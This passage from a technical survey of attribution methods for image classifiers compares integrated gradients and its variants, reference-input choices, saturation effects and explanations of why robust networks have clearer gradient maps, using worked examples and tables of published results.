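| min(x, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| min(2x, 1.5 − x) | 0.55 | 0.45 |

This works well for a few features. Testing every colour value of a 224 by 224 image in both directions would take about 300,000 runs, and combinations of pixels would take many more.

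*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorem differently, as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But completeness and linearity are compatible, since integrated gradients satisfy both. The survey also says the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because each follows from its own assumptions. That is a fair account of the bicycle example, but it doesn't justify using a contribution to answer a question about small changes.

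### Other impossibility results

Requirements for an attribution method can conflict even after one has chosen which question it should answer. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no single attribution method can in general be both *robust*, meaning that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the attribution, and *recourse sensitive*, meaning that the attribution points towards a change that achieves the user's goal. Their counterexamples cover integrated gradients, SHAP and SmoothGrad.

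A simple example is the score x², with a user who wants to reach a score of 1 and can change x by at most 1. The user has to increase x from 0.5 but decrease it from −0.5, so a useful attribution is positive at 0.5 and negative at −0.5. If the attribution changes gradually, it must be 0 somewhere between these points, where it gives no direction even though at least one would work. Fokkema and colleagues suggest allowing a method to return several attributions, which could include both directions at x = 0.

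*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features that carry nearly the same information. If two pixels always have the same value, one trained network may rely on the first and an equally accurate network on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them. A ranking that stays the same either is wrong about one network or leaves the two pixels tied. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn about the data from the ranking, but less serious for a saliency map, which explains one network and should change if the network does.

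### A question about the world

Some readers want a map to show which features are related to the true label. Neither sensitivity nor contribution guarantees this, because both describe the network. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) criticises popular methods for giving importance to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the target but help the model remove interference from other features.

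Suppose the brightness of an object is s + d, where s indicates its class and d is the lighting, which varies independently of s. The background's brightness is just d. A network can recover s by subtracting the background from the object:

(s + d) − d = s

The background alone carries no information about the class, but the score's derivative with respect to it is −1, and integrated gradients with a black reference assign it −d. *Explainable AI needs formalization* cites proofs that gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Shapley values can all give suppressors nonzero importance. These attributions describe the network correctly, because it does subtract the background. They mislead only a reader who takes them as evidence that the background and the class are related.

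### Agreement between methods

An experiment on language models provides evidence against trusting attributions more because several methods produce similar ones. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studied features from sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many components that are mostly inactive. It compared SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input and a simple baseline with the effects of changing the features directly.

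Methods that agreed more with each other did not agree more with those effects, and most of the associations with faithfulness disappeared after statistical correction. The attributions for individual examples carried some information about the direction of an effect, but averaging over examples removed it. The methods also recovered inserted signs of positive or negative sentiment well above chance, but failed to locate deletions. These results come from text rather than images, but the three one-feature functions show that the same thing can happen in any network. Every complete method gives 0.5 for these functions, and none of them can predict what a small change will do.

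## Whether integrating along a path removes the effect of saturation

The path of integrated gradients starts where the score still rises, then crosses the flat stretch on its way to the image. In real networks, the derivatives along the flat stretch are often far from zero, so it can add to the map, unlike in the two-input network, where those derivatives are zero.

### Large derivatives on a flat stretch

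A flat score along the path can hide large terms that cancel between pixels, and integrated gradients total each pixel's terms separately. The following function adds a second part to the saturated network:

F = min(1, x1 + x2) + 5(x1 − x2)·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The added part is 0 until the two inputs sum to 1, and then depends on the difference between them. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α, so their difference is always 0. F therefore rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the line and stays at 1 over the second half.

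| Stretch of the path | ∂F/∂x1 | ∂F/∂x2 | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| α from 0.5 to 1 | 5(2α − 1) | −5(2α − 1) | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| Whole path | | | 1.75 | −0.75 |

The contributions still add up to 1, as completeness requires. But the flat half influences both of them more than the steep half does, and it makes the contribution of x2 negative.

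*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) shows the same pattern for a photograph. From α = 0.3 onwards, the score barely changed along the path, yet the derivatives stayed large. Gradients at different points of the path tend to be similar, so the same irrelevant pixel can receive credit at step after step, and the unwanted terms often do not cancel.

### Splitting the path

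Miglani and colleagues measured how much of the map comes from the flat stretch. They split the path at the point where the logit reaches a chosen share of its total rise, and computed integrated gradients separately for each part. If the share is 90 per cent, the contributions in the steep part add up to 90 per cent of the rise, and the other 10 per cent comes from the flat part. The table gives averages over their 2,500 photographs. Similarity is the cosine between two maps, which is 1 if they are proportional.

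| Network | Size of flat map ÷ size of steep map | Similarity, steep and flat | Similarity, steep and whole | Similarity, flat and whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2.48 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 1.73 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The ordinary map therefore looks more like the flat part than the steep part in all three networks. The individual derivatives were smaller on the flat part, but the flat part covered more of the path. In the worked example, the flat map is 2.5 times the size of the steep one, close to the figure for Inception-v3. When the split was moved to 99 per cent of the rise, the flat map was still 1.57 times the size of the steep one in Inception-v3, but only 0.76 times its size in VGG-19.

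Miglani and colleagues compared the quality of the maps by greying out pixels in the order each map ranked them, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measuring the area between the two output curves. An area of 0 means that the ranking doesn't affect the output. For Inception-v3, the map from the steep part of the path scored 0.284, the map from the whole path 0.249 and the map from the flat part 0.157. The order was the same for the other two networks. Dropping the flat part raised the score by 10 to 17 per cent across the three networks. The map from the steep part was also the most stable when they added slight noise to the image.

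Explaining the probability instead of the logit can have a similar effect, because the softmax factor p(1 − p) shrinks the derivatives wherever the network is nearly certain along the path. Miglani and colleagues do not consider this a general solution, because the probability can also level off well below 1, where the factor is large.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

Kapishnikov and colleagues change the path, so that it passes through fewer places with large derivatives. Their algorithm starts at the reference input and repeats these steps:

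1. Compute the derivative of the score for every pixel that has not yet reached its final value.
2. Select the 10 per cent of these pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only the selected pixels towards their values in the image.

At each step, the path changes pixels whose derivatives are small and leaves those to which the score is most sensitive until later. A pixel's contribution in a step is its derivative times its change, so this order keeps stray contributions small. Completeness still holds because the path starts at the reference input and ends when every pixel matches the image. The steps for one image cannot run in parallel, since each depends on the one before.

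A free path can pass through images unlike any photograph. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues can force the path back to the straight line at points called "anchors". They scored the maps on how well they detected the pixels that human annotators had marked, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | ImageNet photographs, Inception v2 | Retina images, Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
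| Gradient | 0.634 | 0.801 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |

On photographs, integrated gradients scored only slightly higher than an edge detector, which does not use the network. The guided path scored higher than both, but without anchors it did worse than the edge detector on the retina images, so the best amount of freedom for the path depends on the task. Combining integrated gradients with SmoothGrad raised the photograph score further, to 0.773, and a guided path with 20 anchors and SmoothGrad reached 0.795.

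The guided path does not always escape a harmful plateau. In the worked example, the two derivatives have the same size everywhere on the diagonal, so the rule moves both inputs together and the path is the straight line again. The result is still 1.75 and −0.75. Other ways of crossing the plateau from (0.5, 0.5) would not help either. Once x1 + x2 exceeds 1,

F = 1 + 5(x1² − x1) − 5(x2² − x2)

This is a sum of separate functions of the two inputs, so each input's contribution depends only on where the path enters the plateau and where it ends.

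### Integrated Decision Gradients

One can also keep the straight path and give its flat steps less weight. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, multiply every derivative by the rate at which the logit is changing along the path:

IDG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂S_c/∂x_i) · (dS_c/dα) dα

Where the logit is flat, dS_c/dα is close to 0 and a step gets almost no weight. Most of the weight falls on a short stretch of the path, which evenly spaced steps may sample poorly. The algorithm therefore first runs the network at 50 evenly spaced points, then distributes another 50 steps in proportion to the logit's rise between those points. In one example, 31 of these 50 steps fell in the first fifth of the path.

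The evaluation used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks. Insertion tests restore the top-ranked pixels to a blurred image and deletion tests remove them from the original. These are the results for ResNet-101:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.498 | 0.181 |
| Steep part only | 0.535 | 0.148 |
| Guided path | 0.547 | 0.155 |
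| Decision-weighted | 0.592 | 0.108 |

The decision-weighted maps came first in all twelve comparisons of network and test. Part of the advantage came from sampling. In a separate run on ResNet-101, weighting alone lowered the deletion score from 0.167 to 0.135, and redistributing the steps lowered it to 0.110.

Walker and colleagues claim that their method keeps the axioms of integrated gradients, including completeness, as long as the score never falls. Their formula does not bear this out. Adding up the attributions of all pixels gives

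IDG_1 + IDG_2 + ... = ∫₀¹ (dS_c/dα)² dα

and this is generally not the difference in score. For min(1, x1 + x2), which never falls as either input grows, the rate of change is 2 over the first half of the path. Each input receives an attribution of 1, for a total of 2, although the output rises only by 1. Dividing by the total would fix this case. If the score falls along part of the path, the weight there is negative, and a pixel that lowers the score receives positive credit. The maps are therefore better suited to ranking pixels than to measuring their shares.

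### IG²

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, replace both the straight path and the black reference input. They begin at the image and work backwards:

1. Choose an example from another class.
2. Record the activations that the network's second-to-last layer produces for this example and for the current image.
3. Change the image slightly in the direction that most quickly brings its activations closer to those of the example.
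4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

The sequence of altered images is the path, and the last image is the reference input. The method integrates the gradient of the original class's score along this path. A pixel gets a large attribution if the score is sensitive to it and changing it also makes the network more likely to classify the image as the other class. Such a path leaves the plateau quickly, because making the image resemble another class usually lowers the original score.

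Their ImageNet comparison included a method that keeps the straight line but draws its reference inputs from real photographs of other classes.

| Method | Agreement with marked object | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black reference, straight path | 0.536 | 0.476 | 0.205 |
| Black reference, guided path | 0.599 | 0.545 | 0.212 |
| Real photographs, straight path | 0.666 | 0.557 | 0.116 |
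| IG² | 0.805 | 0.656 | 0.115 |

On the deletion measure, using real photographs gave almost all of the improvement without a new path. IG² was clearly ahead on the other two measures. It also adds choices, including which example to use from the other class, which layer to compare, and the size and number of steps.

### Newer methods and vision transformers

Splitting the path, guiding it and weighting it by the logit's rise all had their original tests on convolutional networks. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, also tested three vision transformers: ViT-Base, EVA-02 and DeiT3. Their method, ERIG, divides the score's change at each step among the pixels. If g_i is the derivative for pixel i, its share of the change is

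w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / (exp(g_1²/τ) + exp(g_2²/τ) + ...)

If the score does not change over a step, the pixels receive no credit for that step, however large the derivatives are. The shares add up to 1, so the method is complete. Every share is also positive, so when the score rises, even a pixel that lowers it receives some of the credit. The setting τ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. An older method, Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), also divides the change in score at each step, but in proportion to g_i².

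The table shows their deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Method | ResNet-101 | ViT-Base | EVA-02 | DeiT3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.388 | 0.649 | 0.726 | 0.679 |
| Guided path | 0.577 | 0.795 | 0.841 | 0.784 |
| IDGI | 0.321 | 0.494 | 0.542 | 0.562 |
| ERIG | 0.327 | 0.490 | 0.537 | 0.556 |

The two methods that divide the score's change did much better than integrated gradients on all three transformers. This suggests that flat stretches harm transformers' maps too, but doesn't prove it, because both methods also use squared derivatives and so divide the credit differently on steep steps. The guided path did worse than the straight one on every transformer, on this measure and on two insertion tests. It also did worse on ResNet-101, where Walker and colleagues had found it better. The two studies used different settings, and the guided path may be sensitive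 to them.

The choice of measure matters here as well. On ViT-Base, IDGI overlapped less with the object's outline than integrated gradients did (0.007 against 0.054), while ERIG reached 0.120. Squaring the derivatives can concentrate the credit in very few pixels, which a test of overlap penalises. Myana and colleagues also report that ERIG's maps change far less than others when the image changes slightly. Stability is weaker evidence in a method's favour, since a map that gave every pixel an equal share would be very stable without showing which pixels matter. Myana and colleagues also caution that stability does not guarantee faithfulness.

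Kim and Lee (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, choose a path based on the image instead of the network's gradients. They use singular value decomposition to write the difference between the image and the reference input as a sum of simple patterns, then add the patterns from largest to smallest, so broad shapes appear before fine detail. They report cleaner maps and better scores than existing path methods on several image datasets.

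### Whether the flat part deserves to go

All of these methods treat the derivatives on a plateau as something to avoid or suppress. Murphy and Shrestha point out that the path decides which parts of a network's behaviour enter the explanation, so leaving out the flat part is a decision about what to explain. The worked example shows what can be lost:

| Method | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
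| Integrated gradients | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1 |
| Steep half only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Guided path | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1 |
| Decision-weighted | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ERIG | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IG² | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

At (1, 1), F depends on the difference between the inputs. Lowering x2 by 0.1 raises F from 1 to 1.45, and lowering x1 by 0.1 reduces it to 0.55. The steep half, the decision-weighted method and ERIG give the two inputs equal credit, so their maps don't show these opposite effects.

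But F stays at 1 if we remove either input alone, and falls to 0 only if we remove both. An equal split, which is also the Shapley value, is therefore a sensible answer to what raised F from 0 to 1. The whole-path figures of 1.75 and −0.75 mix these contributions with the local sensitivities of 5 and −5, so they are neither the sensitivities nor a good guide to what happens when we remove an input. It is clearer to report the attributions from the steep part of the path as the contributions and the gradient at the image as the sensitivities.

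IG² uses the direction that the steep-only methods discard. Suppose the output serves as the representation and the path should bring it to 0. Starting from (1, 1), the fastest way is to lower x1 and raise x2, which reaches 0 at about (0.91, 1.11). The path stays on the plateau's side of the line x1 + x2 = 1. Its contributions explain why F is higher at the image than at this nearby point, rather than how the image compares with black.

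In real networks, the flat part of the path carries at least some information. In a test by Miglani and colleagues, its ranking of pixels scored a little over half as much as the steep part's, and a useless ranking would have scored about 0. The test may also have favoured the steep part, because it replaced pixels with the same grey the path started from. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the score and the size of the gradient along the path before trusting the total, and comparing the ordinary map with a split one if the flat part contributes heavily.

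### What the image is compared with

A better path does not correct for a poor reference input. Integrated gradients multiply by x_i − x′_i, so with a black reference they give black pixels no credit. Zhuo and Ge illustrate this with a photograph of a Doberman, where the map credits the white background but not the dog's black coat. The guided path also gives black pixels no credit, because it never changes a pixel that already has its final value. The decision-weighted method has the same problem because it too multiplies by x_i − x′_i. ERIG can credit black pixels, since its shares depend only on derivatives.

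A white reference has the same problem with white pixels. Averaging the maps from a black and a white reference avoids missing either color completely, but no choice of reference is best for all images. In tests by Kapishnikov and colleagues, the score of integrated gradients on photographs rose from 0.655 with a black reference to 0.667 with black and white, and to 0.689 with two random images. On retina images, the score fell from 0.833 with a black reference to 0.824 with black and white, and to 0.791 with two random images.

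*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) also aims to reduce the dependence on one reference input, and connects the sampling of references with the weighting of steps along a path. Such sampling can make saturation worse. Suppose that we draw reference inputs evenly from the straight line between black and the image, and average their maps. The derivative at α counts only for references that lie before α, so its weight in the average is α:

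(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ α · (∂S_c/∂x_i) dα

The end of the path, where the score is usually flat, then counts most. In the worked example, the contributions become about 1.17 and −0.92.

Even a fixed choice such as "zero" can mean different things in equivalent networks. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same digits with every value lowered by 1, and adjusted the constants in its first layer to compensate. If w holds a unit's weights, b its constant and m the shift, then

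w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The activations, the outputs and the gradient map all stay the same. Gradient times input changes because it multiplies the same derivatives by different pixel values. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero also change.

If the score depends on a single pixel x and equals 3x, a pixel value of 0.2 contributes 0.6 relative to a baseline of 0. In the shifted version, 1 is subtracted from the pixel's value, giving −0.8, and the score becomes 3x + 3, so it is still 0.6. The contribution relative to 0, however, is now 3·(−0.8) = −2.4. It changes because 0 means black in the original and white in the shifted version, so the digit is compared with a different picture in each map. Using −1 as the baseline in the shifted version, where it means black, restores the contribution of 0.6.

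Kindermans and colleagues found that setting the reference to the lowest pixel value in the data solves the problem for a uniform shift, but not when a checkerboard is added to every image. They also designed a shift from a drawing of a cat, limited to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. The second network classified the digits exactly as before, but the integrated gradients explanation for one of them showed a cat, whether the reference was zero or the lowest pixel value.

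They conclude that a reliable method should give the same map for both networks. Integrated gradients do so if the reference shifts together with the images, because

(x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′

After the checkerboard shift, an image of uniform value no longer represents black, so comparing with it introduces the checkerboard pattern into the saliency map. This shows the risk of assuming that a number means no signal without checking how the network's inputs encode the absence of one. A person would notice a cat in the map of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar error would be much harder to spot in a model of sound or language.

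## Why gradients of arbitrary logits still look meaningful

Adding the same function g of the input to every logit could put any pattern into a network's gradient maps without changing its predictions. The classification task therefore doesn't require a logit's gradient to outline the object, but in ordinary networks it does so to some extent. Nishankar and colleagues found that a larger share of the brightness falls on the object in raw gradient maps than in a random map.

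*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) describes the loss gradients of ordinary networks as noise-like, and finds that gradients closely resemble the input image only in networks trained to resist small changes to the input. An explanation therefore has to account for both the weak order in ordinary networks and the much stronger order in robust ones.

### Reading a logit as a density

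Srinivas and Fleuret use an idea that goes back to John Bridle in 1990. A classifier's logits can also define a probability density, which says how common each image is and how often it occurs with each class:

p(x, c) = exp(z_c(x)) / Z

Z is the total of exp(z_c(x)) over all classes and all possible images. Dividing p(x, c) by its sum over the classes gives softmax again, so the density agrees with the network's ordinary probabilities. If all C classes are equally common, the density of images within class c satisfies

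log p(x | c) = z_c(x) − log(Z/C)

Nobody can compute Z for real images, but it is the same for every image, so it disappears on differentiation:

∂ log p(x | c)/∂x = ∂z_c(x)/∂x

The gradient of a logit therefore shows which small changes would make the image more typical of the class, under a model of images that the classifier implicitly contains. Srinivas and Fleuret call this model the *implicit density model*. They hypothesize that logit gradients look orderly to the extent that it matches the real images of the class.

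Ordinary training does not ask for such a match. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) splits the density into two terms:

log p(x, c) = log p(c | x) + log p(x)

Ordinary training maximises only the first term, the log of the correct class's probability, and not the second, which measures how common the image is regardless of its class. Adding g to every logit changes only the second term.

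A small example shows what this freedom does to a map. Suppose images have two pixels, s and d, which vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. Pixel s averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B. Pixel d belongs to the background and averages 0 in both. The first network's logits are the true log-densities, up to a constant:

z_A = −(s − 1)²/2 − d²/2

z_B = −(s + 1)²/2 − d²/2

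The second network simply has z_A = s and z_B = −s. In both networks z_A − z_B equals 2s, so they give the same probabilities for every image. At s = 0.5 and d = 2, their gradients over (s, d) are:

| Score | Density network | Linear network |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | (0.5, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Log-odds of A against B | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The background has no effect on the decision, but it dominates the density network's logit map because a value of 2 is unusual there. So even a perfect implicit density model would produce a map that describes the images of a class better than it describes the choice between classes.

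### Four versions of one network

To test the hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret needed a way to improve the implicit density model. They used *score-matching*, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005. Statisticians call the gradient of a log-density its "score", which has nothing to do with a class score. The method fits this gradient to the data without computing Z. With f for the log-density, it minimises the average over the training images of

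[sum over pixels i of ∂²f/∂x_i²] + ½·|∂f/∂x|²

Minimizing the first term makes the log-density curve downwards around the training images, and minimizing the second makes it nearly flat at them. Together, these effects put the training images near peaks. For example, if a single pixel x has average 0 and variance v, and f is −k·x²/2, then the objective is −k + k²·v/2. This is smallest at k = 1/v, the correct value for a normal distribution.

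Second derivatives take a lot of computation for a large network. Srinivas and Fleuret instead checked whether the logit falls when they add faint noise to the image, which takes one extra forward pass. They also had to penalise extreme curvature, since the logit could otherwise form an ever sharper spike at each training image.

They trained an 18-layer ResNet in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. All four used a smooth non-linear function in place of ReLU, because a ReLU network has no curvature to train.

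| Training | What it adds to the usual loss | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score-matching | A reward for logits that peak at training images | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | A reward for logits that rise when noise is added | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | A penalty on the squared length of the logit's gradient | 76.60% | 80.07% |

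The last column reports a test of the implicit density model. Srinivas and Fleuret started from random inputs, used gradient ascent to increase a class's logit, and classified the resulting images with a separately trained network. None of the images looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and penalised networks were smoother and less noisy. The gradient maps of these two networks also looked clearest, and those of the anti-score-matched network looked noisiest.

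They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy remained. The score-matched and penalised networks did best and the anti-score-matched network did worst. The two best networks might just tolerate altered pixels better, so Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test on the ordinary network using all four sets of maps. The maps from the same two networks again did best, and the results on CIFAR-10 followed the same trend.

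Srinivas and Fleuret changed the training and saw the maps change with it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between existing networks. But in the second deletion test, two other networks' maps were better than the ordinary network's own map at finding pixels that the ordinary network could do without. Those maps contain no direct information about the ordinary network, so they probably did well because they show where the useful parts of a photograph are, which is information about the data.

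The plain penalty is also a problem for the account, because it keeps only the second half of the score-matching objective, yet its generated images were recognisable more often than those from score-matching. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that penalised networks model the density without explicit training for it, but did not settle why. The order of the two methods also depends on the settings. The best of 20 combinations of settings for score-matching reached 85.64 per cent on generated images, with an accuracy of 75.37 per cent. A tenfold change in one setting reduced the first figure to 63.96, so the best result may be partly due to luck.

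The evidence is weakest for ordinary networks, whose gradients raised the puzzle. When Srinivas and Fleuret added random noise to real images, the ordinary network's implicit model assigned the noisy versions a higher likelihood than the originals on average, so it matches the data poorly. The experiments show that a better match makes maps clearer, but not that ordinary training produces a better match. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary gradient descent may act as a mild gradient penalty, but they don't otherwise explain why ordinary training would produce one.

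A later experiment suggests that ordinary networks contain more information about images than their raw gradients show. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) generated recognisable images from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, without further training. Following the gradient pixel by pixel usually produces adversarial patterns. Fort and Whitaker instead adjusted the image at many scales at once, from a single block of colour up to 224 by 224 pixels. Adjusting a coarse scale moves many pixels together, so much of the fine speckle in the gradient cancels. Working at many scales also biases the result towards the statistics of natural images, so some of the realism comes from the method and not from CLIP.

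### Adversarial training

Robust networks have the clearest gradients, known as *perceptually aligned* gradients. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which alters each training image within a small limit to raise the loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the altered image. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that more robust face classifiers generally had more recognisable gradients. The gradients of the adversarially trained classifiers traced the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face.

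Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that score-matching and adversarial training have similar effects, since both discourage abrupt changes around the training images. Joint energy-based models provide some support for this. As *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes, these models treat the logits as a density and train the classifier and the density together. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* cites reports that this joint training makes image classifiers more resistant to adversarial changes.

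Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer an explanation that does not involve densities. If an adversary may change every pixel by at most a small ε, the worst change raises the loss L by about

ε · (|∂L/∂x_1| + |∂L/∂x_2| + ...)

Adversarial training therefore acts much like a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives, which favours a few large derivatives over many small ones. Suppose a network has weights w1 and w2 on two pixels, and the second pixel carries a weaker signal, so the weights must satisfy w1 + 0.8·w2 = 1. The sum of absolute weights is smallest at (1, 0), where the second pixel has no effect. The squared length is smallest at about (0.61, 0.49), where both pixels contribute.

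Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for a close variant of adversarial training on networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of very wide networks and very small ε. In their experiments on deeper networks, adversarial training lowered the sum of absolute derivatives and made the maps sparser on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 this happened even when the limit on the change to each pixel was small enough to barely affect accuracy. As the theory predicts, the maps did not become sparser on a standard measure when they instead limited the total squared change to the image.

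Sparsity cannot fully explain why some maps are clear, though. Srinivas and Fleuret's gradient-norm penalty also acts on the squared length, so it does not favour sparse gradients, but it still made the maps clearer.

Robust training does not prevent adding g to every logit either, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. Adding g changes neither the adversary's choice nor the loss on the altered image, so an adversarially trained network could have a teapot in all its logit maps and be just as robust. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) argues that the gradients of robust classifiers resist arbitrary manipulation because the adversary uses those gradients during training. This holds for the gradient of the loss, where a small, fast wave would give the adversary something to exploit, but not for the gradients of individual logits.

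### Changes that real images never show

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain clear maps by the image changes that robust networks ignore. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel combinations, which can be pictured as a thin curved surface, or *manifold*. Small changes along the surface lead to other plausible images, while changes off it lead to images that never occur in the data. A network is *off-manifold robust* if it responds less to changes off the surface than to changes along it.

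Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in the data, so the manifold is the line x1 = x2. The scores 2·x1 and x1 + x2 then agree on every real image. The first has gradient (2, 0), which is the sum of an on-manifold part (1, 1) and an off-manifold part (1, −1). The second has gradient (1, 1), with no off-manifold part. A saliency map of the first score therefore highlights only one of the two pixels, which looks like speckle, while a map of the second highlights both. Srinivas and colleagues prove that for very small random changes to the input, the share of a network's response due to off-manifold changes equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold.

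This suggests why a plain gradient penalty works. The penalty applies equally in all directions, but the network needs on-manifold sensitivity to classify images, while it can lose off-manifold sensitivity without losing accuracy. In the example, the penalty is smaller for (1, 1), whose squared length is 2, than for (2, 0), whose squared length is 4. Srinivas and colleagues argue for this explanation but cannot show rigorously that robust training always has this effect.

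They tested it by training networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, each at increasing strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As robustness increased, the off-manifold response fell while the on-manifold response stayed about the same. With still more robustness, the on-manifold response also fell, along with accuracy.

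Srinivas and colleagues measured the clarity of the gradients by comparing each one with the gradient of log p(x | c) from a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates such gradients directly. Over the same range, the similarity rose, peaked at intermediate robustness, and then fell. Lunk and colleagues found that sparsity kept increasing with the adversary's limit, so the sparsest map need not be the one that looks most like an image.

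The comparison with diffusion models cannot distinguish the off-manifold account from the density account, because log p(x | c) is what a logit resembles under the density account. The two accounts differ on backgrounds. Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a *signal*, which carries information about the class, and a *distractor*, which does not. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier's probabilities lie entirely in the signal. A density model must also describe the distractor, as the two-pixel example showed.

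To distinguish the two accounts, they added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distractor and put noise on either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much greater for a robust network. This favours their account over the density account for robust networks, though the task is simple. In collections with many varied classes, the background often helps identify the class, so there may be no distractor for a map to leave out.

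### Gradients in empty blocks

If clear gradients mark only the signal, the gradients of ordinary networks should mark it less well. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* tested this by training new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest. When the gradients came from standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the new networks were more accurate with the smallest-gradient pixels whenever less than 40 per cent of the image remained. When the gradients came from robust networks, the largest-gradient pixels gave higher accuracy, and their lead grew with the strength of the adversarial training. The largest-gradient pixels also did better for a simple fully connected network with standard training on photographs of house numbers.

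A likely reason is feature leakage, which the paper found in images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other. Standard networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on these images. Their gradients highlighted the pattern, although setting it to zero almost never changed a prediction. The leakage disappeared when the digit was in the top half of every image.

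A simple sum reproduces the effect. In this example, each image has five positions. One contains 1 for the first class or −1 for the second, and the other four contain 0. The score x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 classifies every image correctly, but its derivative is 1 at all five positions. The paper proves that standard training of a very wide network with one hidden layer can also produce equally large gradients wherever a signal could appear. *Feature Averaging* (2024) finds that gradient descent in two-layer networks tends to combine features that are meaningful separately, which may explain this result.

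The same example shows how robustness can help, a question the paper leaves open. If an adversary can change each position by 0.35, it can lower the sum for the first class from 1 to 1 − 5·0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong answer. A robust network could instead count only the part of each value beyond ±0.35. After the attack, the signal is 0.65 and still adds 0.30, while the other positions add nothing. On the original image, this network's derivative is 1 at the signal and 0 elsewhere. The paper found such a pattern in a network trained against changes of this size.

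Both maps are accurate. Robust training made one clearer by changing what the network computes, so a clear map from a robust network cannot show how an ordinary network reaches its output. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) cites the argument that the quality of an explanation depends on the trained network as well as on the attribution method.

Averaging gradients along a path does not remove the effect. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) computed integrated gradients for a standard network on the same kind of images and found substantial attribution in the meaningless block, although the network was highly accurate.

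### The decision or the data

The density reading gives a way to separate what a logit map says about the decision from what it says about the data:

∂z_c/∂x = ∂ log p(c | x)/∂x + ∂ log p(x)/∂x

The first term is the gradient of the class's log-probability, which describes the decision. The second describes how typical the image is under the network's implicit model, whatever its class. It equals the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities, so one can compute both terms for any network. In the two-pixel example, the density network's logit gradient of (0.5, −2) splits into a decision term of (0.54, 0) and a data term of (−0.04, −2).

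In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) penalise the second term during training and report less attribution in the meaningless blocks. This does not by itself show that the network relies on the blocks less, because subtracting log(exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_C)) from every logit would make the second term 0 everywhere without changing a prediction. They also report that their networks are more robust to altered pixels, which is better evidence that the decisions changed.

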